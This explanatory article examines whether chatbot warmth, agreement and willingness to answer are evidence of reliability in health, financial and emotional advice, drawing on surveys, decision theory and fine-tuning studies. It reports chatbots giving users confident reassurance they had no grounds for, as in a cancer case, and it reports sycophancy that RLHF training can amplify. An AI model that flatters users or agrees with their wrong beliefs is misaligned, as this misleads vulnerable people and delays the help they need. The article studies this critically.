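# Trust signals from AI chatbots: when cooperation is evidence of reliability in health, money and counselling

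## What counts as a trust signal, and where people rely on one

Chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People now ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and marriages as well as homework and computer code. Many of these people cannot judge an answer by its content, so they go by how sure it sounds, how well it reads, whether it names a source and whether it is kind. A *trust signal* is any feature of a chatbot's answer or presentation that a user may take as a sign that the answer is right, whether or not it is good evidence of that.

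Many of these signals come from *model cooperation*, which means answering the user's request, agreeing, being warm, and offering to work together on the problem. *Reliability*, by contrast, is how often a system correctly answers a given kind of question when a given kind of user asks it.

In 2025, Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old father and trained psychologist from Killarney in Ireland, had a sore throat that would not go away. His father had had cancer, and he asked ChatGPT whether he might have it too. ChatGPT was cooperative and reassuring. It told him cancer was "highly unlikely", according to Noor Al-Sibai's *ChatGPT Told a Man His Symptoms Were Fine*, which retells an interview he gave to the Daily Mail. When he reported that he could swallow a cookie again after starting on blood thinners, ChatGPT called this a "very encouraging sign". In another message, reproduced by the Indian news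 outlet Mathrubhumi, it referred to "no red-flag symptoms", although trouble swallowing is a standard warning sign of oesophageal cancer. Storyboard18's *When Chatbots replace Doctors* (2025) quotes the gentlest message: "I will walk with you through every result that comes." Some months later, doctors found that Tierney had stage-four oesophageal cancer. He told the Mail that he had perhaps felt the reassurance "was more than likely right".

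The newspaper saw extracts from the conversation, and accounts differ on what came before it. According to MedBound Times' *A Father Trusted AI Over Doctors*, Tierney went to hospital early on and came home with reflux tablets, which would make people responsible for part of the delay. The OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), an entry in its register of AI incidents, has a summary labelled "AI generated", so it is hardly independent confirmation. Tierney himself granted that the chatbot had the odds about right. Most men of 37 with a sore throat do not have cancer, but he did, and he could not have known it from the tone of the replies.

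### Four forms of cooperation

The simplest trust signal is a chatbot doing what the user asks. Tierney wanted to know whether he had cancer, and ChatGPT gave him an estimate. A model can produce an estimate by processing the question and writing a plausible reply, even without the facts a good answer depends on. In this case the most important fact was the condition of his oesophagus, which no chatbot could examine. Whether a chatbot answers readily depends mostly on what its developer built it to attempt.

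Agreement is cooperation with the user's opinion. An answer that merely follows the user's view is right exactly when the user is, so it gives no new evidence that the view is correct. Tierney offered a hopeful interpretation of his symptoms, and the chatbot repeated it with encouragement. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong *sycophancy*.

*Warmth* is language that leads a user to infer good intentions, for example by being empathetic, informal or validating. It is part of how an answer is worded, so the same sympathetic sentence can open a message that rightly tells someone to go to hospital or one that wrongly tells them to stay at home.

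Working jointly means asking questions, proposing next steps and offering to check. This form comes closest to reliability, because a question can bring in a fact that changes the answer, but only if the model asks the right question and uses the reply. The Eve Appeal's *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about ‘red-flag’ symptoms* (2026) describes 25 tests in which staff of this British cancer charity posed as patients. In one, ChatGPT recommended a restrictive diet for persistent bloating without asking about other illnesses that would make the diet unsuitable. In another, the patient had been bloated for more than three weeks, a leading symptom of ovarian cancer. ChatGPT advised seeing a doctor but kept offering diet tips, and it did not mention ovarian cancer even after the testers explained that the patient had already changed her diet and was getting worse. Twenty-five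 tests are too few to give an error rate, but they show that a user can supply an important new fact and still not get the answer it calls for. An offer to check is weaker evidence of reliability than a question, because the check has not happened yet.

Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that a fluent and polite answer seems competent because of the halo effect, the habit of inferring one good quality from another. They add that human-like language invites social responses which bypass critical evaluation, and that people trust a tool that saves effort because it "works". They suggest that users should think of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose attentiveness serves the organisation that deploys it. Their argument draws on earlier research and includes no new measurements. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed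 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and found that perceived expertise predicted trust while perceived human-likeness did not. The finding on human-likeness is only weak evidence against Gulati and Oliver's argument. If a smooth manner makes a chatbot seem expert, its effect will appear in the ratings of expertise, and a questionnaire cannot separate the effect of manner from that of expertise.

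### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers had clarified much of this vocabulary before chatbots existed. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust between people at work as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and accepts this vulnerability whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Trust is needed only when the trusting party has something to lose.

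They also asked what makes someone worth trusting, and settled on three qualities. Ability is skill in some particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles which that person accepts. A party can have any of these without the others. Their example is a mentor who means well but does not know who in the company should hear what, and who can do real damage to a protégé's career. A warm chatbot invites the same mistake. Its language suggests benevolence, and the user credits it with ability. (Whether the benevolence is real is a further question, but even a wholly sincere adviser may know nothing about throats.)

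*Trustworthiness* means having the qualities that make trust deserved. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actual from perceived trustworthiness. People form their impression of a system from minimal cues, often automatically, so they may see a safe system as untrustworthy or an unsafe one as trustworthy. Engineers can work on the system's actual qualities, but they cannot program people's impression of it.

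The standard account of trust in machines is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as an attitude of expecting that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues' "willingness" is closer to an intention. Lee and See prefer to define trust as an attitude because they want to separate the steps that lead to action. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may lead to action. Time pressure, workload and effort can intervene along the way. Below, *trust* means a user's attitude of expecting the system to serve them well when they cannot be sure it will, and *reliance* means acting on the system's advice, whatever the user's attitude to it.

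Everett and colleagues report that some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI at all. On this view, we can trust only something that has goodwill or a sense of obligation, and we can only rely on a machine, as we rely on a chair. These philosophers may be right about what trust ought to mean, but users trust AI anyway, and we can still ask whether the system they are using warrants that trust.

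*Over-reliance* is following advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See describe similar failures with automation. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, while paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Tierney over-relied, whereas someone who dismisses a correct instruction to go to the emergency department under-relies and may be harmed just as badly. A user who doubts every answer equally will follow fewer wrong ones but also reject more right ones. Lee and See instead recommend trusting a system for each function according to how well it performs that function. A chatbot may be good at explaining a hospital letter and poor at judging a lump, so one overall level of trust will be wrong for at least one of those tasks.

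A person can also rely on a chatbot without trusting it. Suppose a warehouse worker cuts his hand on a Friday night and cannot pay for a clinic visit. He thinks a chatbot's medical advice is little better than a guess, but he asks anyway and follows its advice to clean the wound, cover it and watch for spreading redness. Mayer and colleagues noted that people may cooperate with a party they do not trust when they lack alternatives. His position is not rare. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not.

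This is not limited to money. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements about as much after hearing from either. In Britain, the DSIT public engagement survey, which the government's science and technology department ran between November 2025 and March 2026, found that 74% of adults worried that information from AI might be inaccurate. Usage was at least 51% in every region, so many people must both use these tools and doubt them. Heavy use of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that people trust them and no evidence that the chatbots are reliable.

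### What makes a context socially sensitive

Misreading a trust signal matters more when a mistake would damage someone's health, savings or safety than when they want a substitute for buttermilk. Some other conditions make the mistake more likely and harder to undo.

How much people rely on a trust signal depends partly on their own state. A frightened person wants to hear that all is well. Everett and colleagues describe people in such positions as reasoning less like scientists than like lawyers with a case to confirm, and they note that people are more likely to trust AI when other demands take up their attention. Tierney was caring for two small children and for his wife, who had been through two difficult pregnancies. Dependence also matters, because a user with no doctor, no adviser and nobody else to confide in has no other opinion to compare with the chatbot's.

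Another is feedback that comes late or never. One of the Edinburgh students told Bouyzourn and Birch that he had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information until he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. He lost some time, and the discovery corrected his trust. Tierney's correction took months. Bad advice about a pension may take decades to show, and after bad advice about a marriage, nobody can see how the marriage would have gone without it.

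The last is the lack of an easy check. A patient cannot test medical advice the way a programmer can run code, and a second opinion may mean a fee, a wait or an embarrassing conversation. Even easy checks often go unused. In a YouGov survey of over 2,000 British women for The Eve Appeal, 23% of those who had taken a gynaecological concern to an AI tool had clicked on the source links, and 24% came away feeling they need not worry. (Fewer than 200 women answered those questions, so the percentages are rough.) Users with neither feedback nor an easy check have to rely mostly on the manner of the answer.

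### How many people ask

In the United States, between a quarter and a third of adults take health questions to chatbots. The West Health-Gallup survey, from late 2025, found that one in four did. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, reported in March that 32% had done so in the past year, 29% of adults about physical health and 16% about mental health. A later KFF poll of 2,480 adults in May found that 29% did so at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. Fewer adults get emotional support from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, put the share at one in ten, and at one in five among adults under 30.

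In July 2026 the Oxford Internet Institute reported that 67% of respondents in Britain trusted large language models for information about health. Deloitte's *Digital Consumer Trends*, a commercial survey, found that 26% of generative AI users in Britain had asked for health advice, and that 38% of those believed the information was always accurate, which is true of no source of medical information.

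The widest count of personal questions also comes from a company, the price-comparison site Uswitch, which had Opinium poll 2,000 UK adults in July 2026. Of these, 43% had asked a chatbot for advice on at least one topic from a list that included physical health (16%), money (15%) and mental health (11%). The list also included holidays (14%), so not all of the 43% had asked about something sensitive. More tellingly, 18% of all adults, and 40% of those aged 18 to 29, had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without checking it with anyone. Uswitch's headline claim that wrong advice has harmed more than five million people deserves less weight, because it is scaled up from roughly 190 respondents, who judged for themselves both that the advice was wrong and that it had caused the problem. The estimate that 1.3 million people lost money is based on about 48 respondents.

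In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false. The share was 69% among those who used AI for health at least monthly and 51% among the rest. Bouyzourn and Birch found a similar pattern in Edinburgh, where frequent users rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.43 out of 5 and infrequent users at 2.85. Students who said they understood how language models work gave lower ratings than those who did not, 3.06 against 3.35. Frequent users may have learned from practice what the tool does well, or people who already trusted it may have used it more. Neither survey tested whether confident respondents were better at spotting wrong answers.

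## Working out how much evidence a signal gives

Friendliness is evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers are friendly less often. Most users never make that comparison. They remember the manner of the answers that helped them and seldom have a collection of wrong ones to compare, so a friendly answer that turns out to be right seems to confirm that friendliness is a good sign. Doctors have a simple rule for the same problem when they judge how strongly a symptom indicates a disease.

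### The rule

The *likelihood ratio* of a trust signal is how often it accompanies right answers divided by how often it accompanies wrong ones. In medicine, the ratio compares patients who have a disease with people who do not. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) illustrates it with a study of smoking and obstructive airway disease. Of the patients with the disease, 28.4% had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years or more, against 1.4% of the people without it. The ratio is 20.4, so heavy smoking is strong evidence of the disease. Smoking the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 to 40 years was about equally common in both groups, at 16.9% and 16.7%. That ratio is 1.01, so this history is almost no evidence either way. Deeks and Altman count ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence in most circumstances.

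To apply the ratio to a chatbot's answer, a user starts from the *base rate*, the share of answers of this kind that are right before any signal is taken into account. The calculation has three steps:

1. Turn the base rate into odds by dividing the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones. If 80% are right, the prior odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1.
2. Multiply: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.
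3. Turn the result back into a probability by dividing the odds by the odds plus one. Odds of 4 to 1 give 4/5, or 80%.

The table applies these steps to 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong. All the numbers are invented.

| Signal | Right answers that have it | Wrong answers that have it | Likelihood ratio | Share right among answers that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | 760 of 800 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 1 | 760 of 950 (80%) |
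| A more selective signal | 640 of 800 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 2 | 640 of 720 (about 89%) |

The friendly tone is worthless as evidence because it accompanies the same share of right and wrong answers, even though it accompanies more of the right ones than the selective signal does. The selective signal doubles the odds of a right answer from 4:1 to 8:1. When it is absent, the chance of a right answer falls to about 57%, since 160 of the 280 answers without it are right.

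The base rate matters as much as the signal. If the chatbot gets only 30% of a harder kind of question right, the same doubling of the odds raises the chance to about 46%, so an answer with the signal is still more likely wrong than right. Even at 89%, one answer in nine is wrong, and whether a user can accept that depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Estimating the ratio is harder than using it. Only two of the 144 people without airway disease in Deeks and Altman's example had smoked so heavily, so the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 20.4 runs from about 5 to 83. A user who has caught a chatbot in three mistakes can estimate a ratio far less precisely. Users can also count the same evidence twice. Two signals with a ratio of 2 each would together raise 80% to about 94%, but only if they are independent both among right answers and among wrong ones. If every fluent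 answer is also polite, a user who has noticed the fluency learns nothing more from the politeness.

### Telling models apart and telling answers apart

A signal can work well for telling a good chatbot from a bad one and still be useless for telling one chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. People often confuse these two uses.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one chatbot is always warm and gets 90% of questions right, while another is always curt and gets 60% right. Someone sees an answer that is equally likely to have come from either, and doesn't know which wrote it. Before reading the tone, this person should expect a 75% chance that the answer is right. Warmth accompanies 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio is 3, and a warm answer is right 90% of the time. Warmth is evidence here only because it identifies the chatbot. A user who opened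 the warm chatbot's app already knows which one is answering and should start from 90%. Within that app, wrong answers are as warm as right ones, so the ratio is 1 and a kind answer should not raise the estimate above 90%.

Courteous staff may be a fair sign that a clinic is well run, but they are just as courteous on the day the doctor misreads a scan. Similarly, if a chatbot has the same manner in every answer, that manner can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones, because its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

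To be evidence of reliability, a signal must vary between right and wrong answers from the same chatbot to the same kind of question. A chatbot may write more gently about illness than about tax, but that difference reflects only the topic, which the user chose. In Tierney's case, the encouragement would have been evidence only if ChatGPT were less encouraging to men with his symptoms who had cancer than to those who did not.

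### Why a person's cooperation can be evidence

People have good reason to read cooperation as a sign of reliability in one another. In *Logic and Conversation*, Paul Grice (1975) pointed out that talk is usually a joint effort with a purpose both sides accept, and that each speaker is expected to contribute what the purpose requires. He called this the cooperative principle. Under its maxims of quality, speakers should try to say what is true, and should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Grice compares this with baking, where someone who needs sugar does not expect a helper to hand over salt. A listener who can presume such cooperation can also presume that the speaker is honest and has evidence for what they say.

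Grice mentions "Be polite" as a maxim that speakers also normally observe, but he separates it from the maxims tied to exchanging information. Much of a chatbot's cooperation consists of warmth and agreement, which belong with politeness. A chatbot can therefore be polite while making claims without adequate evidence.

Grice also describes a clash between maxims, where a speaker cannot give as much information as the listener needs without going beyond her evidence. Tierney's question created such a clash because ChatGPT could not examine his oesophagus. A careful friend who could not examine him would be vague or say she could not tell, and her vagueness would be useful information.

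Grice's simplest reason why a listener should presume that speakers follow the maxims is that people do in fact follow them. They learned to as children, and telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. He also hoped to show that following the maxims is rational for anyone who cares about giving and receiving information, though he was unsure he could. These reasons do not apply to a chatbot. A language model produces a plausible false sentence by the same process as a true one, so telling the truth is no easier for it. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) also warns that the assumptions guiding human conversation may differ from those on which language models operate. A chatbot may still follow the maxims most of the time, but a user needs evidence about that chatbot before presuming that it does.

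A costly signal can be informative where good manners are not. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can learn from an applicant's education when they cannot observe ability before hiring. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying, so he does better to take the wage of 1 without studying. A more productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, so he studies. Education then sorts the workers perfectly, even though it makes nobody in the example more productive.

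Education sorts workers by ability only if it is harder for the less able. If it took every worker the same effort, all of them would make the same choice and employers could learn nothing from it. A signal that takes a lot of effort is therefore uninformative unless it takes the less able more. Among human advisers, answering detailed follow-up questions meets this condition, because an expert does it easily while a bluffer has to work hard and may slip. A kind tone takes both about the same effort, so even in a person it is little evidence of ability. For a chatbot, fluent detail no longer meets the condition either, because a model uses about the same computation to write three assured paragraphs whether they are right or wrong.

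Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happens when a signal no longer takes effort to produce. They studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring an application to the job took effort, and tailoring predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. An application one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Once models could do the tailoring, employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply, and it no longer predicted success among the workers they hired. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where written applications carried no information, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

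Those applications came from people using models, so the study does not measure the accuracy of chatbots' own answers. It does show that readers can rightly rely on careful writing as evidence for years, then lose that evidence when careful writing becomes easy to produce. Similarly, a detailed answer tailored to a user's own rash or mortgage once implied that somebody had spent time on the problem, but it no longer does.

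### When free talk is worth believing

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. Such talk can still inform the listener if both want the same outcome. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything she knows and be believed, but if their interests are directly opposed, her words give the listener no information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed the cases in between and found that talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

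Suppose an adviser knows what share of a client's savings should go into a certain fund. The right share could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. The client wants to invest exactly that share, but the adviser earns commission and wants the client to invest 12 percentage points more. If the client believed exact figures, the adviser would add 12 points to each. If the client expected this and subtracted 12, the adviser would have a reason to add more. Exact figures therefore can't keep a stable meaning, but rough ones can. The most informative arrangement has two messages, "a little" when the right share is below 26% and "a lot" when it is above. The client responds by investing the midpoint of the range, 13% or 63%. When the right share is exactly 26%, the adviser wants the client to invest 38%, which is 25 points from either midpoint, so he has no reason to prefer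 one message. Below 26% he does better with "a little", and above it with "a lot", so he has no motive to lie.

A bias of one point would allow seven distinguishable messages, and a bias of 25 points or more would allow none useful to the client. Listeners who suspect a conflict of interest should therefore trust the broad direction of the advice but not its precision.

How much evidence a chatbot's answer gives depends heavily on whose interests shape it. When Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots with a salesperson, they claim that the deploying organisation's interests diverge from the user's. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when their instructions include such a divergence. It put eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the adviser's position. Each model received the true value (a number between 0 and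 1), a bias and the payoff rule, and then wrote a message to the receiver.

The models revealed far more than a self-interested adviser would in theory. On a scale from 0 (the message carries no information) to 1 (it reveals the value fully), their messages averaged about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative arrangement possible under the theory. The models' average excludes Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often. The models generally stated the true value plus their bias rather than a rough category. Telling them to maximise their own payoff or that honesty was important made a negligible difference.

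This is encouraging about candour, with two reservations. First, the researchers' statistical receiver estimated the size of the exaggeration from the data and removed it, whereas a user who did not know about the bias would act on an inflated number. Second, the models started with the truth, as the adviser does in Sobel and Crawford's model, but an adviser whose shared interests make him honest may still not know the truth.

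### Vigilance, reputation and liability

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide largely because everyone is watching where the others are going. Like Mayer and colleagues, they hold that an informant needs both competence and benevolence, and that both can change with the topic and the circumstances. In their example, Joan is generally trustworthy about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

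People are reasonably good at judging how much evidence a signal gives. Sperber and colleagues report experiments in which three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before. *Under the Influence* (2026) summarises research showing that adults also track incentives. For instance, they find scientific research less credible once they learn that it was privately funded. But precise judgements take effort, so people also fall back on general impressions. Sperber and colleagues describe a study in which people judged strangers' trustworthiness from a photograph shown for a tenth of a second, and their judgements correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit. This shows how quickly people form an impression, but not whether the impression is correct.

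Hearers' vigilance also changes how speakers behave. Someone who deals with the same people repeatedly may gain from misleading them once but damage their own reputation by doing so. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) defends the view that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of this vigilance, which the philosopher Kourken Michaelian had questioned. If Sperber is right, a human adviser's friendly confidence is informative partly because someone will remember that confidence if the advice turns out badly.

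*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that chatbots break this connection. A person who speaks fluently and confidently loses reputation over time if her confidence proves unjustified. A model trained to produce what readers prefer can sound just as fluent and confident without being accountable in this way. Users' vigilance may work as it does with people, but the cues it responds to don't mean the same thing when they come from a chatbot. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that a cooperative, non-confrontational tone may itself lower vigilance, but presents this as a risk, not a measured effect.

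Professional liability further strengthens the human case. Theorists often treat talk either as fully verifiable, so that a speaker can withhold facts but not lie, or as having no consequences. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as the ends of a continuum. A doctor or a licensed financial adviser is somewhere between them, because false advice can bring a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. A sensible doctor therefore answers when she knows the answer and refers the patient to a colleague when she does not. Her willingness to answer then varies with her knowledge from one question to the next, as a likelihood ratio above 1 requires.

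A chatbot has no licence or career to lose. Its developer can lose customers and lawsuits, which gives the company a reason to make its product more accurate overall. But those penalties do not make the model more hesitant when it is about to give a wrong answer, unless the company trains it to be.

### The best case for treating cooperation as evidence

A defender of trust in chatbots can still make a respectable argument from the developer's position. Spence noted that signalling costs take the place of reputation for job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to become known for honest signals. Developers' chatbots, however, answer the same public every day, and a reputation for false answers would lose the developers money. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points to economic research in which repeated dealings and a reliable record make costless talk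 credible. Developers also train for helpfulness and accuracy together, so when a model cooperates well, a capable team has often worked hard to make it accurate too. The candour that Hasani Balyani and colleagues found is consistent with this argument.

Most of this may well be true, and it justifies a higher base rate for a chatbot whose developer has much to lose than for an unknown app that sounds equally kind. Once the user has chosen the chatbot, the base rate already includes that advantage. The developer's reputation is at stake in every answer, right or wrong, so the cooperative manner of any single answer adds no evidence that the answer is right.

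Concern for reputation also gives a developer reason to fix only the errors that customers notice and trace to the chatbot. The argument from reputation is therefore weakest when feedback comes late or never, as often happens with the questions on which users most need to rely on it. If customers cannot check the answers and reward the product that pleases them, a developer can build a good reputation by making the chatbot pleasant rather than accurate.

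But a developer could make cooperation informative by training a model to cooperate selectively. Suppose a chatbot would get 80% of questions right if it answered them all, and it learned to answer 95% of the questions it would get right but only 50% of the ones it would get wrong. Its willingness to answer would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.9, and about 88% of its answers would be right. These numbers are invented too, and only a count of a real chatbot's right and wrong answers could show whether its willingness to answer is evidence that the answer is right.

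## Reading warmth, agreement and praise

Developers train chatbots partly on what people like, and people like answers that are kind to them and take their side. A developer who wants a chatbot to cooperate selectively may therefore have to undo some of that training.

### How training can reward agreement

Once a language model can produce fluent text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF rewards accuracy only as far as raters can recognise it, and a rater can see that an answer about pensions sides with the user without knowing whether it is correct.

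Training on human ratings can make a model more sycophantic even if raters don't prefer agreement most of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that sycophancy grows when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highly rewarded ones. In an invented example, a user states a wrong belief, and the model would agree in 30 of 100 possible answers. Of the 30 highest-scoring answers, 18 correct the user and 12 agree. Because 40% of these answers agree, training towards them pushes agreement up from 30%. If only 6 of the 30 had agreed, the same training would have made the model less sycophantic.

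The early evidence dates from 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to the human ratings used in training, because people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* found that Google's PaLM models became more sycophantic with size and with training to follow instructions. They would even agree with a plainly wrong sum if the user did. Training to follow instructions differs from training on ratings, so ratings are probably not the only cause.

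The best-known public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too much. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, notes that one laboratory has since documented a change in its training objective. Users had done nothing differently, and many could have taken the extra approval as a judgment of their ideas.

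### Making a model warmer on purpose

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth itself has a downside. They took 1,617 conversations that people had shared publicly and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's answers in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, which means they trained the finished models a little further, using the rewritten answers. The models were Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

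The original and warm versions answered the same questions from four tests, on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.43 points. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's web summary of the same title (2026), most models dismiss the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

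Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London"). These additions changed the gap between warm and original models:

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
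| Question and an emotion (anger, happiness or sadness) | 8.87 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger increase in errors, 10 to 30 percentage points. The averages in the table pool all five models and all four tests, and even the largest only just enters that range, so the upper part of the range must come from particular models under particular conditions. For someone who asks a warm chatbot a plain question, 7.43 percentage points is the better estimate. That is still a large relative increase, on average about 60% over the original models' error rates across the tests.

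Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an average increase of 6.99 points.

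For the most important check, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold style, direct and unemotional, and fine-tuned three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. If fine-tuning on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have done worse too. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, also increased errors, but by less and not consistently.

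### Was warmth the cause?

All five models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, which challenges the explanation. They fine-tuned three small models, two of them newer than any in the Oxford study, on conversations from the same public collection. They made a warm version of each model and a neutral version trained on the original answers.

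The neutral versions got worse too. On the test of common falsehoods, Llama-3.1-8B lost 9 points whether its training answers were warm or neutral. On general knowledge, the DeepSeek model lost 14 points after neutral training and only 5 after warm training. Three question sets scored for accuracy appear in both studies, giving nine comparisons between a warm model and its neutral version. The warm model did worse in four, better in four and equally well in one. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the decline comes from a mismatch between chatty training conversations and short factual tests.

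This objection is serious, but it doesn't refute the Oxford result. Shi and colleagues' models had about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and small models are easier to damage. In the Oxford study, too, only the smallest model lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also trained on almost ten times as many conversations. Their explanation doesn't explain why the larger Oxford models stayed accurate after cold training but became less accurate after warm training. But the cold answers were also more concise and direct, which may have helped for reasons unrelated to warmth. Training a neutral version of a large, current model would help settle the question, but neither team did this.

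Shi and colleagues' own results also give some evidence against warmth. When the fine-tuning examples were chosen to resemble the tests, warm training reduced factual accuracy only slightly. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, the honesty scores of all three warm models fell, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Models trained to use a different tone for each kind of task had smaller drops on this test or improved. Making every answer warm may therefore do the most harm when someone is pushing for a particular reply.

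No comparable experiment covers the leading models of late 2026. *FIGS* (2026) did test eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. Sycophancy therefore persists in models newer than those in the Oxford study, but *FIGS* cannot show whether warmth causes it because it did not compare warm and neutral versions of the same model.

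### The likelihood ratio of a warm answer

The Oxford average gives a rough likelihood ratio for warmth. Assume that the original models get 20% of questions wrong, so the warm ones get 27.43% wrong, and that a user is equally likely to meet either kind. Out of 1,000 answers from each:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warm models | 726 | 274 |
| Original models | 800 | 200 |
| Share that are warm | 47.6% | 57.8% |

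The ratio is 47.6 divided by 57.8, or about 0.82, so warmth is slight evidence that an answer is wrong. The user should expect 76% of answers to be right before noticing the tone, and 73% of warm answers to be right. If the user had expressed sadness, the ratio would be about 0.75, provided the original models still got 20% wrong. Both ratios are far from the 0.1 that Deeks and Altman count as strong evidence. If Shi and colleagues are right about the cause, the ratio between warm models and equally fine-tuned neutral ones could be close to 1.

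This ratio compares different models, not different answers from the same model. A user who already knows that a chatbot is always warm should start from a base rate of 73% instead of 80%. Switching to a curt chatbot would help only if it were more accurate, and curtness alone is hardly better evidence of accuracy than warmth.

### What agreement does to people

Agreement can vary from one answer to the next, so it could in principle be informative. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put 11,587 messages to 11 AI models and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do. The messages included requests for personal advice, statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong.

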